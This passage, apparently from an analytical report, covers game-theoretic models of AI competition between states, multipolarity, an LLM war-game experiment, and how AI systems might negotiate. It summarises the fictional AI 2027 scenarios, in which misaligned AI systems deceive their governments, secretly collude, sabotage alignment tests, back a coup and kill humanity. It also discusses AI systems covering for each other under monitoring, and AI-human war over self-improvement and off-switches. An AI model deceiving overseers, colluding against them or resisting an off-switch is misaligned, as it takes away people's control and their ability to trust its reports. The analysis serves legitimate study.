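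Tan's players race because the loser gets nothing. If the loser were sure of a share, going second would be less bad and each player could afford to wait longer. With the same numbers as before (a catastrophe that costs each player 100, an even chance of success and a deployment cost of 10), a larger share has the following effect:

| Loser's share of the prize | Prize at which it pays to go first | Prize at which the leader expects to gain |
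|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 120 |
| 25% | 40 | 160 |
| 40% | 100 | 200 |
| About 45% | 220 | 220 |
| 50% | Never | 240 |

At about 45 per cent, the suicide region disappears, and the players deploy only when deployment is good for both of them together. In general, this share is (1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*). It approaches one half as the catastrophe becomes larger, so a token payment would not be enough. With an equal split, neither player wants to go first, because the leader pays the cost of deployment and gets no more than the follower. They might then delay even a system worth deploying, although Tan considers some extra delay a useful margin for error when the danger is hard to measure.

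Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to share the profits of AGI. This has the same commitment problem, because a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to pay, and a developer that expected this would race as if losing would earn it nothing. As with joint ownership, a government that fears for its independence would want some control over the system as well as a share of the profits.

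Another option is to make reckless deployment more expensive. Tan proposes that developers deposit money before they deploy and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. A catastrophe harms every developer and so cancels out, but this penalty doesn't because it falls only on the leader. In the model, delaying deployment until the prize reached 220 would require a penalty of 200 for a failed system, which is twice each player's loss from catastrophe. No one could deposit that much, but a penalty of 50 would still raise the prize at which going first is worthwhile from 20 to 70. A developer that expected to rule the world might still accept losing its deposit.

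Inspections would help while both players were far from finishing, since each could see that it had time to be careful. Near the end, inspections could backfire, because a player that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own, much like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model who learns that the second team is close. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize, so that players have less to fear from learning that a rival is about to deploy.

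Rivals could also start sharing before the race is over. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes enforce itself. If the leader shares its discoveries gradually, the laggard does not have to rely on what an all-powerful winner will do later, and either side can stop if the other cheats. But the leader has to choose discoveries that will not help the laggard re-enter the race.

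## More than two powers

A leader and a laggard who agree to share technology may still worry about a third developer outside the deal. Three or more powers can also form alliances, leave it to others to stop a dangerous rival, or act as mediators. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s about whether having more than two powers makes war more or less likely.

### One power, two or many

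Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the world moved from two powers towards many. Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), summarises their two reasons. With many powers, an opponent on one issue can be an ally on the next, whereas with two camps the same countries oppose each other in every dispute. Each government also divides its attention among more rivals, so it reacts less strongly to any one of them and arms races escalate less easily.

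Kenneth Waltz thought that divided attention was dangerous. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he argued that two great powers always know who threatens them and who has to respond. When there are several, each can leave the response to another, and an ambitious state can hope that its opponents will never unite, as German leaders hoped before both world wars. Neville Chamberlain could treat Czechoslovakia in 1938 as a faraway country that the British knew nothing about, but Truman could not treat Korea that way in 1950, because any loss for the United States looked like a gain for the Soviet Union.

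The other half of Waltz's case was about alliances. In 1914 Germany needed Austria-Hungary, its main ally, so when Austria-Hungary went to war, Germany had to follow. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and tried to present the United States with a fait accompli. The United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on one of them, which it could do because its safety did not depend on either. Waltz (2000) added that as the number of powers grows, it becomes harder to compare their strength and to guess how firmly a coalition will hold. In Fearon's terms, this is an increase in private information.

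Waltz accepted that two powers tend to overreact to each other. He considered overreaction a lesser evil than miscalculation, because at worst it wastes money on weapons and perhaps leads to limited wars. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) points out that those wars might not have seemed limited to people in Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia. Waltz's ranking is also doubtful for AI, because a developer that overreacts to its rival may drop its safety precautions, and the resulting accident could harm everyone.

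Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a world with one great power is durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs. Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, replied that such a world produces its own wars. The United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. A small state that refuses to accommodate the only great power can't find another one to protect it, so it has reason to try to improve its position on its own, which is likely to bring it into conflict with the great power. The great power could avoid these conflicts by withdrawing, but Monteiro did not think this would clearly make the world more peaceful overall.

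His argument qualifies Clifton's conjecture that conflict becomes less likely once one actor dominates. But the American lead after 1991 fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage. Small states could resist because defeating and occupying them was expensive, and some could hope to acquire nuclear weapons. If AI made resistance hopeless, these wars might disappear, but the small states would be no better off.

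### When power and benefits don't match

Scholars also disagree about whether peace is more likely when powers are evenly matched. One school thinks it is, because an even balance restrains everyone's demands. The other expects peace when one side is much stronger, because the weaker side would be foolish to fight. In Powell's (1996) model of two states, from *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, war is least likely when each state's share of the benefits matches its share of the power, contrary to both views.

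In the model, A and B bargain over territory worth 1. A has a chance *p* of winning a war and currently holds a share *q* of the territory. Both know *p* and *q*, but neither knows how much harm the other would suffer in a war. In Powell's main example, each state's harm is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.8 but holds only half of the territory. B can offer A more, but does not know how much A would need to keep the peace. If war would cost B less than 0.4, B concedes nothing, and there is a 30 per cent chance that A's costs are low enough for it to attack. If war would cost B 0.8, B raises A's share to 0.7, and the risk of war falls to 10 per cent. Averaged over all of B's possible costs, the probability of war is 21 per cent.

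If *g* is the gap between *p* and *q*, the probability of war is *g* − *g*<sup>2</sup> for gaps up to one half and 25 per cent for larger gaps. Two states have no reason to fight if they are equally strong and share the territory equally, or if one has nine tenths of both the power and the territory. If that stronger state held only half of the territory, the probability of war would be 24 per cent. It would also be 24 per cent if the states were equally strong and one held nine tenths of the territory.

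The 25 per cent ceiling depends on the range of costs Powell chose. The more general result is that the risk of war is lowest when power and benefits match, and it holds for any beliefs about costs as long as the states aren't risk-seeking. This fits Fearon's finding that lopsided power does not cause war by itself, and it suggests one reason the path to transformative AI matters. Existing borders, trade rules and alliances roughly reflect the power of those who negotiated them. A sudden AI breakthrough could, within months, change who would win a war, while the division of benefits stayed the same. A slower transition would give the parties more chances to adjust.

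Powell held the balance of power fixed, so his states do not worry about future decline as they do in the shifting-power model. He also noted that a two-state model cannot capture coalitions. With three powers, A's chance of winning depends on which side the third one joins, so it is no longer a single number. We therefore can't use the result to judge whether five powers are safer than two.

### What the historical record can show

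There are few historical systems to compare, and the Stimson Center notes that most had three or more great powers. The main example of a two-power system is the Cold War, although Britain and France in the eighteenth century may be another. The main example of a one-power system is the period since 1991. Nuclear weapons arrived at almost the same time as the two-power world, so either could explain the long peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. Waltz himself later wrote that nuclear weapons would restore much of the simplicity that a world of many powers lacks. There has not yet been a long period with many comparable powers and nuclear weapons.

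Scholars disagree on how to count powers. Three studies each classify the world of 1919 differently, as having one dominant power, several balanced powers, or several unbalanced ones. Motin (2024) points out that many analysts now see three great powers (China, Russia and the United States), but that the modern era has no earlier example of exactly three.

Wayman tried to separate two meanings of a bipolar world. In one, two states hold most of the power; in the other, states have formed two hostile camps. Either can exist without the other. In the Second World War, several comparable powers fought in two camps. By the early 1970s, the camps in Europe had loosened, though there were still two superpowers. AI could reproduce the wartime pattern if many comparable developers lined up behind two governments.

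For the years 1815 to 1965, Wayman classified power as bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the great powers' combined capabilities.

| | Two states held more than half | Power was more widely spread |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years | 66% | 34% |
| Share of great-power wars that began then | 73% | 27% |
| Share of those wars that were large | About 25% | About 75% |

Wars were slightly less frequent when power was widely spread, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Wars in those periods were much larger and included both world wars. This supports Waltz's fear that allies who need each other will drag one another into a general war.

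Wayman's correlation is weaker support than it looks. Wayman counts two thirds of the period, about a hundred years, as bipolar, but only twenty of those years fall in the Cold War. Most come from before 1945, when Waltz thought the world had many powers. Waltz would have classified the years differently, and with so few large wars, that could change the result. Wayman found that the correlation shrank with some other cut-off points, though it did not reverse.

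The evidence on camps is less consistent. In the twentieth century, alliances tended to loosen before periods with less war, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but in the nineteenth century they tended to loosen before periods with more war. Wayman suggested that rising hostility might have caused both the wars and the loosening, because governments that expected trouble left their alliances to keep their options open.

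Studies also disagree about whether an even division of power is safer. Powell lists findings that an even balance is safer, that a lopsided one is safer, that the answer changed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, that both extremes are safer than the middle, and that there is no relationship at all. He suggests that the findings disagree partly because the researchers did not take into account who already held what.

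According to the Stimson Center's reading of the literature, a world of many powers has more wars, but mainly civil wars and small ones. This looks like the reverse of Wayman's finding, though Wayman counted only wars between states that involved a great power. The political scientist Joseph Grieco, whom the Stimson Center quotes, saw very little logical or empirical reason to think that the number of powers affects the chance of war. The historical record is too limited to prove him right, but it gives no good reason to favor either two AI powers or five. Evidence about what particular third parties do is more useful.

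### What a third power adds to a bargain

The simplest effect of adding powers is that more pairs could go to war. Two powers form one pair, three form three, and five form ten. If each pair independently had a 5 per cent chance of going to war in a given decade, the chance of at least one war would be 5 per cent with two powers, 14 per cent with three and 40 per cent with five.

Pairs are rarely independent or equally dangerous, though. Wayman criticises a measure by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita that counts possible pairs of alliance blocs. For 1960, treating Finland and Mongolia as an eleventh bloc raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have. Many of the ten pairs among five AI powers might have nothing to fight about, and two rivals might behave better because each feared a third.

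Coalitions have a deeper effect, because they can remove the bargaining range. Suppose three equally strong powers share a prize worth 1, any two of them would certainly defeat the third, and war costs each attacker 0.1. If the shares are equal, each power has 0.33, but two of them could attack the third and split the prize, which would give each 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Unequal shares don't help, because some pair always has a combined share of two thirds or less and could get 0.8 by attacking. A division that no pair wants to overturn exists only if war costs each attacker at least a sixth of the prize. In Fearon's model of two powers, by contrast, there is a range of acceptable deals however little war costs.

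Such a coalition also has to hold together. The intended victim could offer one of the attackers 0.45 to change sides. Once the victim is gone, the two attackers would face each other alone, so the one that expects to be weaker at that point has reason to keep the victim alive. Attackers who can't trust each other to share the gains may therefore choose not to attack a vulnerable rival.

States can also form coalitions to stop any one power from dominating, which scholars call balancing. More states make more such coalitions possible. A state with two rivals faces one possible alliance between them, while a state with four rivals faces eleven. But balancing works only if the followers are strong enough together to counter the leader. If the leader in AI is twice as capable as each of four followers, together they have twice its capability. If it is sixteen times as capable, they have only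 a quarter. The same lead in time creates a larger capability gap when progress is faster, so balancing is much more promising in a gradual transition.

A coalition strong enough to stop a rising power may still not act, because each member would like the others to bear the burden. Suppose a rising power threatens several states, and any one of them could stop it alone. The state that acts would lose 2 units, but every threatened state, including that one, would gain 3. If only one state is threatened, it acts, because it comes out 1 unit ahead. If two are threatened, each would rather let the other act and gain the full 3. Suppose they can't agree whose turn it is, and each acts with the probability that makes acting and waiting equally attractive to the other. There is then a 44 per cent chance that neither acts. With four threatened states, the chance that none acts rises to 58 per cent.

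A version of Waltz's worry about divided responsibility applies to deterrence by sabotage. MAIM relies on rivals to disrupt a bid for dominance, but each rival might prefer that another take the risk of retaliation. They could agree in advance to share the burden, but each would then have to trust the others to do their part.

A third power can also help two others reach a deal. Wayman writes that it can propose terms that either side would reject if they came from the enemy, decide the dispute if both sides let it, or offer neutral ground, as France did in 1968 when the United States and North Vietnam agreed to meet in Paris. In AI, a country that both rivals trusted could inspect data centres and confirm that each was keeping to an agreement, without revealing either one's methods to the other. It could also hold deposits, such as the chips in Patell and Guest's escrow proposal. An outsider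 can help with both private information and commitment, but only if it is independent of both sides and strong enough to protect what it holds.

Shared interests that cut across the main conflict can make rivals more moderate, as Deutsch and Singer hoped, but governments can also exploit disputes that divide their opponents. Wayman's example is the Soviet Union, which won favour with Arab governments that disliked communism by arming them against Israel. A power that is losing one dispute may stir up another to split its opponents.

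### Language models in a simple game of war

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, May 2026) reports an experiment on whether a third player makes conflict more likely. The players were large language models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each period, every player chose to attack or do nothing, without seeing the others' choices. The game ended as soon as anyone attacked.

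The instructions ranked the outcomes without giving them numbers. The best was to attack while the other player did nothing, followed by peace, then by both players attacking. The worst was to do nothing while the other player attacked. Within a single period, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so restraint makes sense only if a player values the peaceful periods that might follow.

The basic game had two players and ended after ten periods if nobody attacked, but the players did not know how many periods there would be. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time: he added a third player, told the two players that there would be exactly ten periods, or let the two players exchange non-binding public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table gives the share of games that ended in an attack.

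| Model | Two players | Three players | Two players, known end | Two players, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Some of the rise from 65 to 81.3 per cent would have happened even if the third player had not changed anyone's behaviour, because a single attack ends the game and three players have more chances to attack than two. If each model had attacked as readily as in the two-player game, and the players had chosen independently, the average would have risen to about 71 per cent. The third player probably also made the models more willing to attack, which would explain the other 10 points. But most of those points come from Sonnet, which never attacked in the two-player game and attacked in six of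 its 20 three-player games. GPT-5's whole increase came from a single game.

The models' written explanations are consistent with this. With a third player, the share of explanations that stressed the danger of being attacked first rose from 28 to 34 per cent, and the share that stressed the value of continued cooperation fell from 51 to 41 per cent. In 51 of the 65 three-player games that ended in an attack, more than one player attacked at the same time.

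Knowing the end date had a larger effect than adding a player, and it affected every model. The players often reasoned backwards that both would attack in period ten, when there was no future left to protect. Restraint in period nine would therefore gain them nothing, and the same argument applied to every earlier period. Sixty of these 80 games ended in the first period. AI powers might reason the same way if they believed that their rivalry would be settled for good on a particular date. An uncertain end date leaves them some reason to keep cooperating.

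Messages reduced conflict even though players were free to lie. GPT-5 sometimes proposed that each side announce any attack one period ahead, which would have removed the fear of surprise. In other games it announced that it was attacking. Of the 34 games with messages that still ended in an attack, 27 had only one attacker, compared with about half in the basic game. Messages seem to have been better at preventing mutual attacks driven by fear than at stopping a player who wanted to exploit the other.

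Chupilkin does not claim that states would behave like this. Language models have learned from many texts on game theory and international relations, so when they act as the theory predicts, they may be repeating it. Results that match Waltz's theory are therefore not independent evidence for it. The game also left out most of the ways a third power could matter. Players could not form alliances, divide a prize, mediate or punish an attacker, and all were equally strong. The game tested whether having more players to fear makes restraint harder, with at most three players.

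The results are more direct evidence about AI systems, but only about these models in this game. The basic instructions ranked the outcomes but didn't specify whether players earned something in every peaceful period, so the models had to guess. Sonnet wrote of a continuing stream of benefits, while GPT-5 often treated the first period as the whole game. A system whose developer gave it clear long-term goals might behave quite differently. The difference between models was also much larger than the effect of adding a third player. In the same two-player game, GPT-5 attacked or was attacked in 19 out of 20 games, and Sonnet in none. This suggests that the way developers train their systems may matter more than the number of systems.

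### Competition that does harm without a war

Many AI powers could also do great damage while remaining at peace. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In one of his stories, companies use AI to automate their management as well as their workforce. The automated companies outperform the others and increasingly trade among themselves. Each does well by the measures its owners set, but together they grow into an economy that no person understands or can stop. That economy gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

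No system in this story has to plan a takeover. Critch argued that the process does not depend on any particular company, because if one slows down to keep people in charge, a less careful competitor takes its customers. He therefore thought people would need ways to control how AI systems interact, in addition to making each system obey its owner.

The speed of growth affects how long careful actors would have to react to a careless one. Suppose nine of ten equally large companies pay for human oversight and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the tenth operates without oversight and grows by 15 per cent. The tenth company would take about 49 years to become as large as the other nine combined. If AI raised the two growth rates to 50 and 100 per cent, it would take less than eight years.

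*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument from companies to culture and government. They think these institutions serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after them, even if nobody intends any harm. The losses may reinforce one another, since people with less economic power find it harder to influence the laws that shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way.

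One objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. If their AI systems served them faithfully, shareholders could order a company to stop poisoning its own customers' water, and voters could tax its profits and share them out. But ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it. A government that gets its money from taxing AI companies, as some governments do from oil, depends less on its citizens' goodwill. This makes the decline of democracy more likely but not certain, since some oil-rich countries have remained democratic.

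A second objection is that faithful AI advisers would foresee the problem and warn everyone. Warnings would help if the cause were ignorance, but Critch's companies are in a social dilemma, where even a well-informed owner may conclude that holding back alone would only mean losing the market to a rival. The owners would need a rule that binds all of them, which a government can impose within one country, as it does with pollution. Across borders, governments would have to trust one another not to relax the rule for the sake of growth, so the commitment problem returns even without a threat of war.

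It is also hard to say how likely any of this is, because both accounts describe a plausible mechanism but neither measures how strong the competitive pressure would be or how quickly institutions would adapt. A slow process gives people more chances to notice and change course than a sudden takeover would. They would do best to act early because, as in Fearon's model, a gradual decline can lead to the same outcome as a sudden one.

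## AI systems as negotiators

If governments and companies let AI systems bargain for them, the systems might inspect one another and bind themselves in ways no human negotiator can. The systems might also bargain on their own behalf. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes both possibilities.

### The deals in *AI 2027*

In the story, OpenBrain leads the American AI industry and DeepCent leads the Chinese one. By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. DeepCent has 10 per cent of the world's computing power, while OpenBrain has 20 per cent and all American companies together have 70 per cent. China would like an arms control treaty, but American diplomats show no interest. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system is working against them. A committee votes on whether to keep using it, and the story has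 a separate ending for each result.

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts the system off and eventually builds Safer-4, which is loyal to its American owners. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, has hidden aims of its own. In July 2028 it secretly contacts Safer-4 and offers to betray its Chinese owners. The two systems agree that Safer-4 will control most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. They also draft a public treaty that seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole deal, but DeepCent-2 tells Chinese leaders only about the treaty. In 2030 the two systems help overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless coup.

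If the committee votes to carry on, neither country's AI system serves its owners. Each convinces its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm. In 2029 the systems propose a peace in which a new system, Consensus-1, will replace them both and supposedly care about the people of both countries. Consensus-1 instead carries out a compromise between the two systems' aims, and in 2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons.

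Consensus-1 makes the deal credible in both endings. The rival AI systems design it together, along with chips that can run nothing else. Both countries then replace their old chips under inspection. If one country broke the agreement when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. Fearon's remedy for dangerous concessions was to transfer power in small steps. Here each step also makes betrayal harder, although the first few give little protection.

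The story's human diplomats consider a verified pause and a joint project in December 2027, but neither government believes that the technology can guarantee the other's honesty. The AI systems succeed where the diplomats failed because, in the story, they know how to build a successor, Consensus-1, that reliably does what its designers intend. Without that skill, they might build one that serves one side or neither.

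An AI negotiator benefits its owners only if it pursues their interests, and they may be unable to tell whether it does. In the first ending, American diplomats warn China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer tests that China can run on its own computers. DeepCent-2 passes, but it has been running security at the company's data centres, so it may have sabotaged the tests.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel from Kokotajlo's organisation, adds a third AI system to the bargain. Two misaligned systems, Agent-4 and Deep-2, put their chance of taking over the world at 10 per cent, yet they obtain three quarters of the resources in space. The remaining quarter goes to Elara-3, which represents the United States and its allies and, unlike the other two, cares about the deaths a war would cause. The bargaining model can explain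 this split. If space is worth 1 and humans have a 0.9 chance of winning a war, they will accept a quarter as long as the war's harm to them would be at least 0.65.

Enforcement is also harder in the sequel, where it takes nearly a year to make enough of the new chips. For the first few months, the parties shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, and hope that less than 5 per cent is hidden. Data centres then gradually come back online, once inspectors can use tamper-resistant devices to confirm that nobody is training AI there. Even at the end of the year, the AI systems aren't sure that they have built their agreement into Consensus-1 correctly. Kokotajlo finds the story a bit too fast and too optimistic, and comments that the United States might have kept racing or a world war might have broken out. He still takes it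 seriously because similar things often happen in the exercises his team runs.

*AI 2027 Response*, an online critique, argues that the deal between the American and Chinese systems is implausible because their power is so unequal and negotiation would involve a lot of friction. In Fearon's model, unequal power doesn't by itself prevent a deal. The inequality is a bigger problem for enforcement, because a much stronger system might cheat while the two are designing Consensus-1, and the weaker one might not notice.

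Kokotajlo's team recommends neither ending. Rodriguez and Cox describe the course it prefers, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Under this plan, the two countries would settle their terms before any AI system could do so in secret.

### Programs that read each other

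A branch of game theory studies what agents can agree on if they can read each other's code. Its standard example is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs such as these for one player:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a higher score whatever the rival does, so two rational players both defect and get 1 each. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game by having each player submit a program that reads the other's program before it moves. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program faces one that defects, and so gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

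This program is fragile, because it defects against any program whose code differs from its own by even one character. If two well-meaning developers each wrote their own version, the two programs would almost certainly defect against each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss a more tolerant alternative called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Nobody can exploit it, because it never cooperates with a program that is going to defect.

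Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs. This is not obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress.

Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs with only partial information about each other, as when one AI system can question another but can't see its internal workings. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation sustainable. It also made cooperation more common in simulations where successful programs spread.

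Duclaux and colleagues see a danger that AI systems could collude with each other. Developers often use one AI system to check another, and the check fails if the two systems cover for each other. Rival governments might want their systems to understand each other well enough to keep a treaty, but the same understanding could help the systems collude against both governments, as they do in the scenario *AI 2027*.

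### Revealing secrets on conditions

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) applies the same idea to private information, the other main obstacle to a bargain. In its example, two countries dispute a territory, and the first doesn't know whether the second's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack by surprise.

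Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each country would lose 0.1 in a war, whoever won. The second country would win with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and the first puts the chance that it is strong at only 20 per cent. An offer of 0.7 would satisfy either type, but would leave the first country with just 0.3. An offer of 0.3 would satisfy only a weak opponent. The first country would then keep 0.7 if its opponent is weak and expect 0.1 from a war if it is strong, which averages 0.58. The first country therefore offers 0.3, and the two fight if its opponent is strong.

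A strong country could try to prevent this by inviting the inspectors in. The first country would then offer 0.7, just enough to avoid a war. But the strong country already expects 0.7 from fighting, and the inspection would expose its weak point, so it does better to keep the inspectors out and go to war.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each country acts through a program that can disclose information conditionally. The second country's program reveals everything only if the first country's program is bound not to exploit the weak point and to accept an agreed division. If the second country is strong, the division might give it 0.8 and the first country 0.2. War would have given them 0.7 and 0.1, so both gain. If the first country's program is not bound in this way, it receives no information and is punished.

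They prove that this works well beyond the example. With such programs, an outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could expect if all the others tried to punish them. These include the outcomes that avoid waste, even where players without such programs would have had a reason to lie. But the theorem doesn't single out one of these many outcomes, and the players may disagree about which to choose.

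### Proving which system is in use

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack the necessary abilities. Unlike a three-line program, a modern AI system consists of billions of numbers, and a rival who had all of them still couldn't reliably predict what the system would do. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical for agents, and that different agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

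Even a perfectly readable system would be useless as a guarantee if it weren't in charge. A government could show inspectors a peaceful system and let a different one control its missiles. It could also use the peaceful system but keep a switch that overrides it, or retrain it after the inspectors leave. The theory assumes that players can't change their programs after submitting them, but governments can change theirs at any time unless something physical stops them.

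A digital fingerprint can show that the system running on a chip matches the one the inspectors examined. But the rival also has to know that the chip's reports are accurate, that the system controls the weapons, and that no other chips matter. The special chips in *AI 2027* are meant to meet these conditions. With them, the rival would have to trust a chip factory and its inspectors instead of a government's promises. That may be easier, but two AI systems can't establish that trust just by talking to each other.

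Revealing the system is also risky, because a rival with a full copy could use it, look for flaws in it, or run it thousands of times to find the lowest offer it would accept. The two sides could instead put both systems into a sealed computer that compares them and releases only the result. They would have to inspect that computer together, without either side secretly altering it.

### Racing to commit

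Conditional commitments help because both sides bind themselves to something they want. Clifton warned of commitment races, which arise when each side binds itself to a threat instead.

Suppose two AI systems are dividing 10 units, and each will get only 1 if they fail to agree. If one visibly binds itself to accept no less than 8, the other can get 2 by agreeing or 1 by refusing, so it agrees. Each system therefore has an incentive to bind itself first. If both bind themselves to 8 before either sees the other's commitment, their demands total 16 units, so they cannot agree and each gets 1.

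Human governments are also tempted to bind themselves, but they do so slowly and usually leave a way out. An AI system might be able to rewrite itself in seconds and leave no way out, so a race to commit first could end before the systems' owners knew it had begun.

The system that commits to a demand earliest does so with the least information. It may not yet know how strong its rival is or how much a conflict would damage either side. In ordinary bargaining, it could lower its demand when it found out. After committing, it can no longer do so, and a mistaken guess about either can lead to war.

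An AI system could reduce the reward for hurrying to commit by binding itself to accept any fair division and resist anyone who demands more. A rival that knew about this policy would gain little by committing to an extreme demand. But the policy works only if the two systems agree on which divisions are fair.

### Two fair rules that clash

Suppose A and B each get nothing if they fail to agree. The possible deals lie on a straight line from 10 for A and nothing for B to nothing for A and 4 for B, so each unit B gives up gets A another 2.5 units.

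A follows a rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. That gives 5 to A and 2 to B. A can defend this as fair because each side gets half of the most it could have gained. B thinks both sides should gain the same amount. If both gain *x*, then *x*/10 + *x*/4 = 1, so each gets about 2.86.

A's demand for 5 leaves only 2 for B, and B's demand for 2.86 leaves only 2.86 for A. They cannot both have what they ask for:

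| | B follows Nash's rule | B follows equal gains |
|---|---|---|
| A follows Nash's rule | A gets 5, B gets 2 | No deal |
| A follows equal gains | A gets 2.86, B gets 2 | Both get 2.86 |

Two AI systems may know exactly what each stands to gain from a deal and be able to keep any promise, yet still end up with nothing. Each would rather give way than lose the deal, but does better if the other gives way. If their developers have already bound them to different rules, neither system can give way.

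The two sides would find it hard to settle the argument by showing that one rule is correct. Nash's rule gives the same deal whatever units each side uses to measure its gains. The equal-gains rule requires a common scale, which the two sides may also disagree about. If B's gains counted double, so that its maximum was 8, equal gains would give each side about 4.44, which is only 2.22 in B's original units. Each side can therefore sincerely believe in the rule or scale that favours it.

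Clifton argues that developers are in effect playing a game when they choose which AI systems to deploy. Two developers may each build a system that is cooperative by its own standards, but the two systems may still fail to cooperate with each other. This problem would not arise within a single jointly owned system, because its owners would have to agree on how much weight to give each owner's interests before building it.

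Stastny, Clifton and colleagues pointed out in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) that researchers had mostly tested cooperative learning methods in games with one cooperative outcome that everyone could accept. When there were several such outcomes and the players preferred different ones, standard methods often failed. They built agents that could follow more than one rule, depending on the circumstances, and found that these agents cooperated significantly more.

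Such flexibility can be exploited, because if A always gives way when B insists on equal gains, B will always insist. A can prevent this by giving way only some of the time. B gets 2 by accepting Nash's rule and 2.86 by insisting when A gives way, so B does better by accepting if A gives way less than 70 per cent of the time. But if B sincerely believes in equal gains and insists anyway, more than 30 per cent of their negotiations will fail. Stastny and colleagues found a fundamental trade-off between being hard to exploit and being able to cooperate with agents that follow different rules.

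Developers could avoid much of the danger by agreeing on a rule in advance, ideally before they knew whom it would favour. They could also choose between the two rules by tossing a coin, which would give A about 3.93 and B about 2.43 on average, both well above zero. Rival developers have a shared interest in discussing their systems' negotiating rules even if they agree on little else, though they might refuse to do so.

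### Bargaining between humans and AI systems

An AI system with its own aims might bargain with humans instead of with another AI system. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses Fearon's theory to argue that such bargains are especially likely to fail. He considers AI systems that can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with human goals, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain because they would lose almost nothing by fighting. The systems would not need their own government to go to war, since they could fight a civil war inside existing countries, as human groups do.

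Both sides are likely to have poor information about who would win a war. Developers test AI systems, but the scores can't be used to predict the outcome of a war. No human army has fought an AI opponent before. Biological weapons might not affect it, and it might fight mainly over networks instead of land. The two sides could also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A leader who is certain of winning has no reason to offer anything, and Goldstein expects humans in particular to be overconfident, because many will assume that AI systems can only ever be obedient tools.

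Commitment is difficult because AI systems keep getting more powerful. They improve, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers use more data and computing power, and they may start to improve themselves. Humans are then like the declining state in Fearon's model, and may prefer to fight while they can still win.

Agreements on the most important issues would change the balance of power. An AI system would be stronger in the next negotiation if it won the right to improve itself, and weaker if it accepted an off-switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right would shift power somewhat.

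He also worries that once a war had started, neither side would know where to stop. Human enemies have often limited their wars by recognising boundaries such as a river, a border or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. He illustrates the choice with these payoffs to one side:

| | Enemy fights a limited war | Enemy fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

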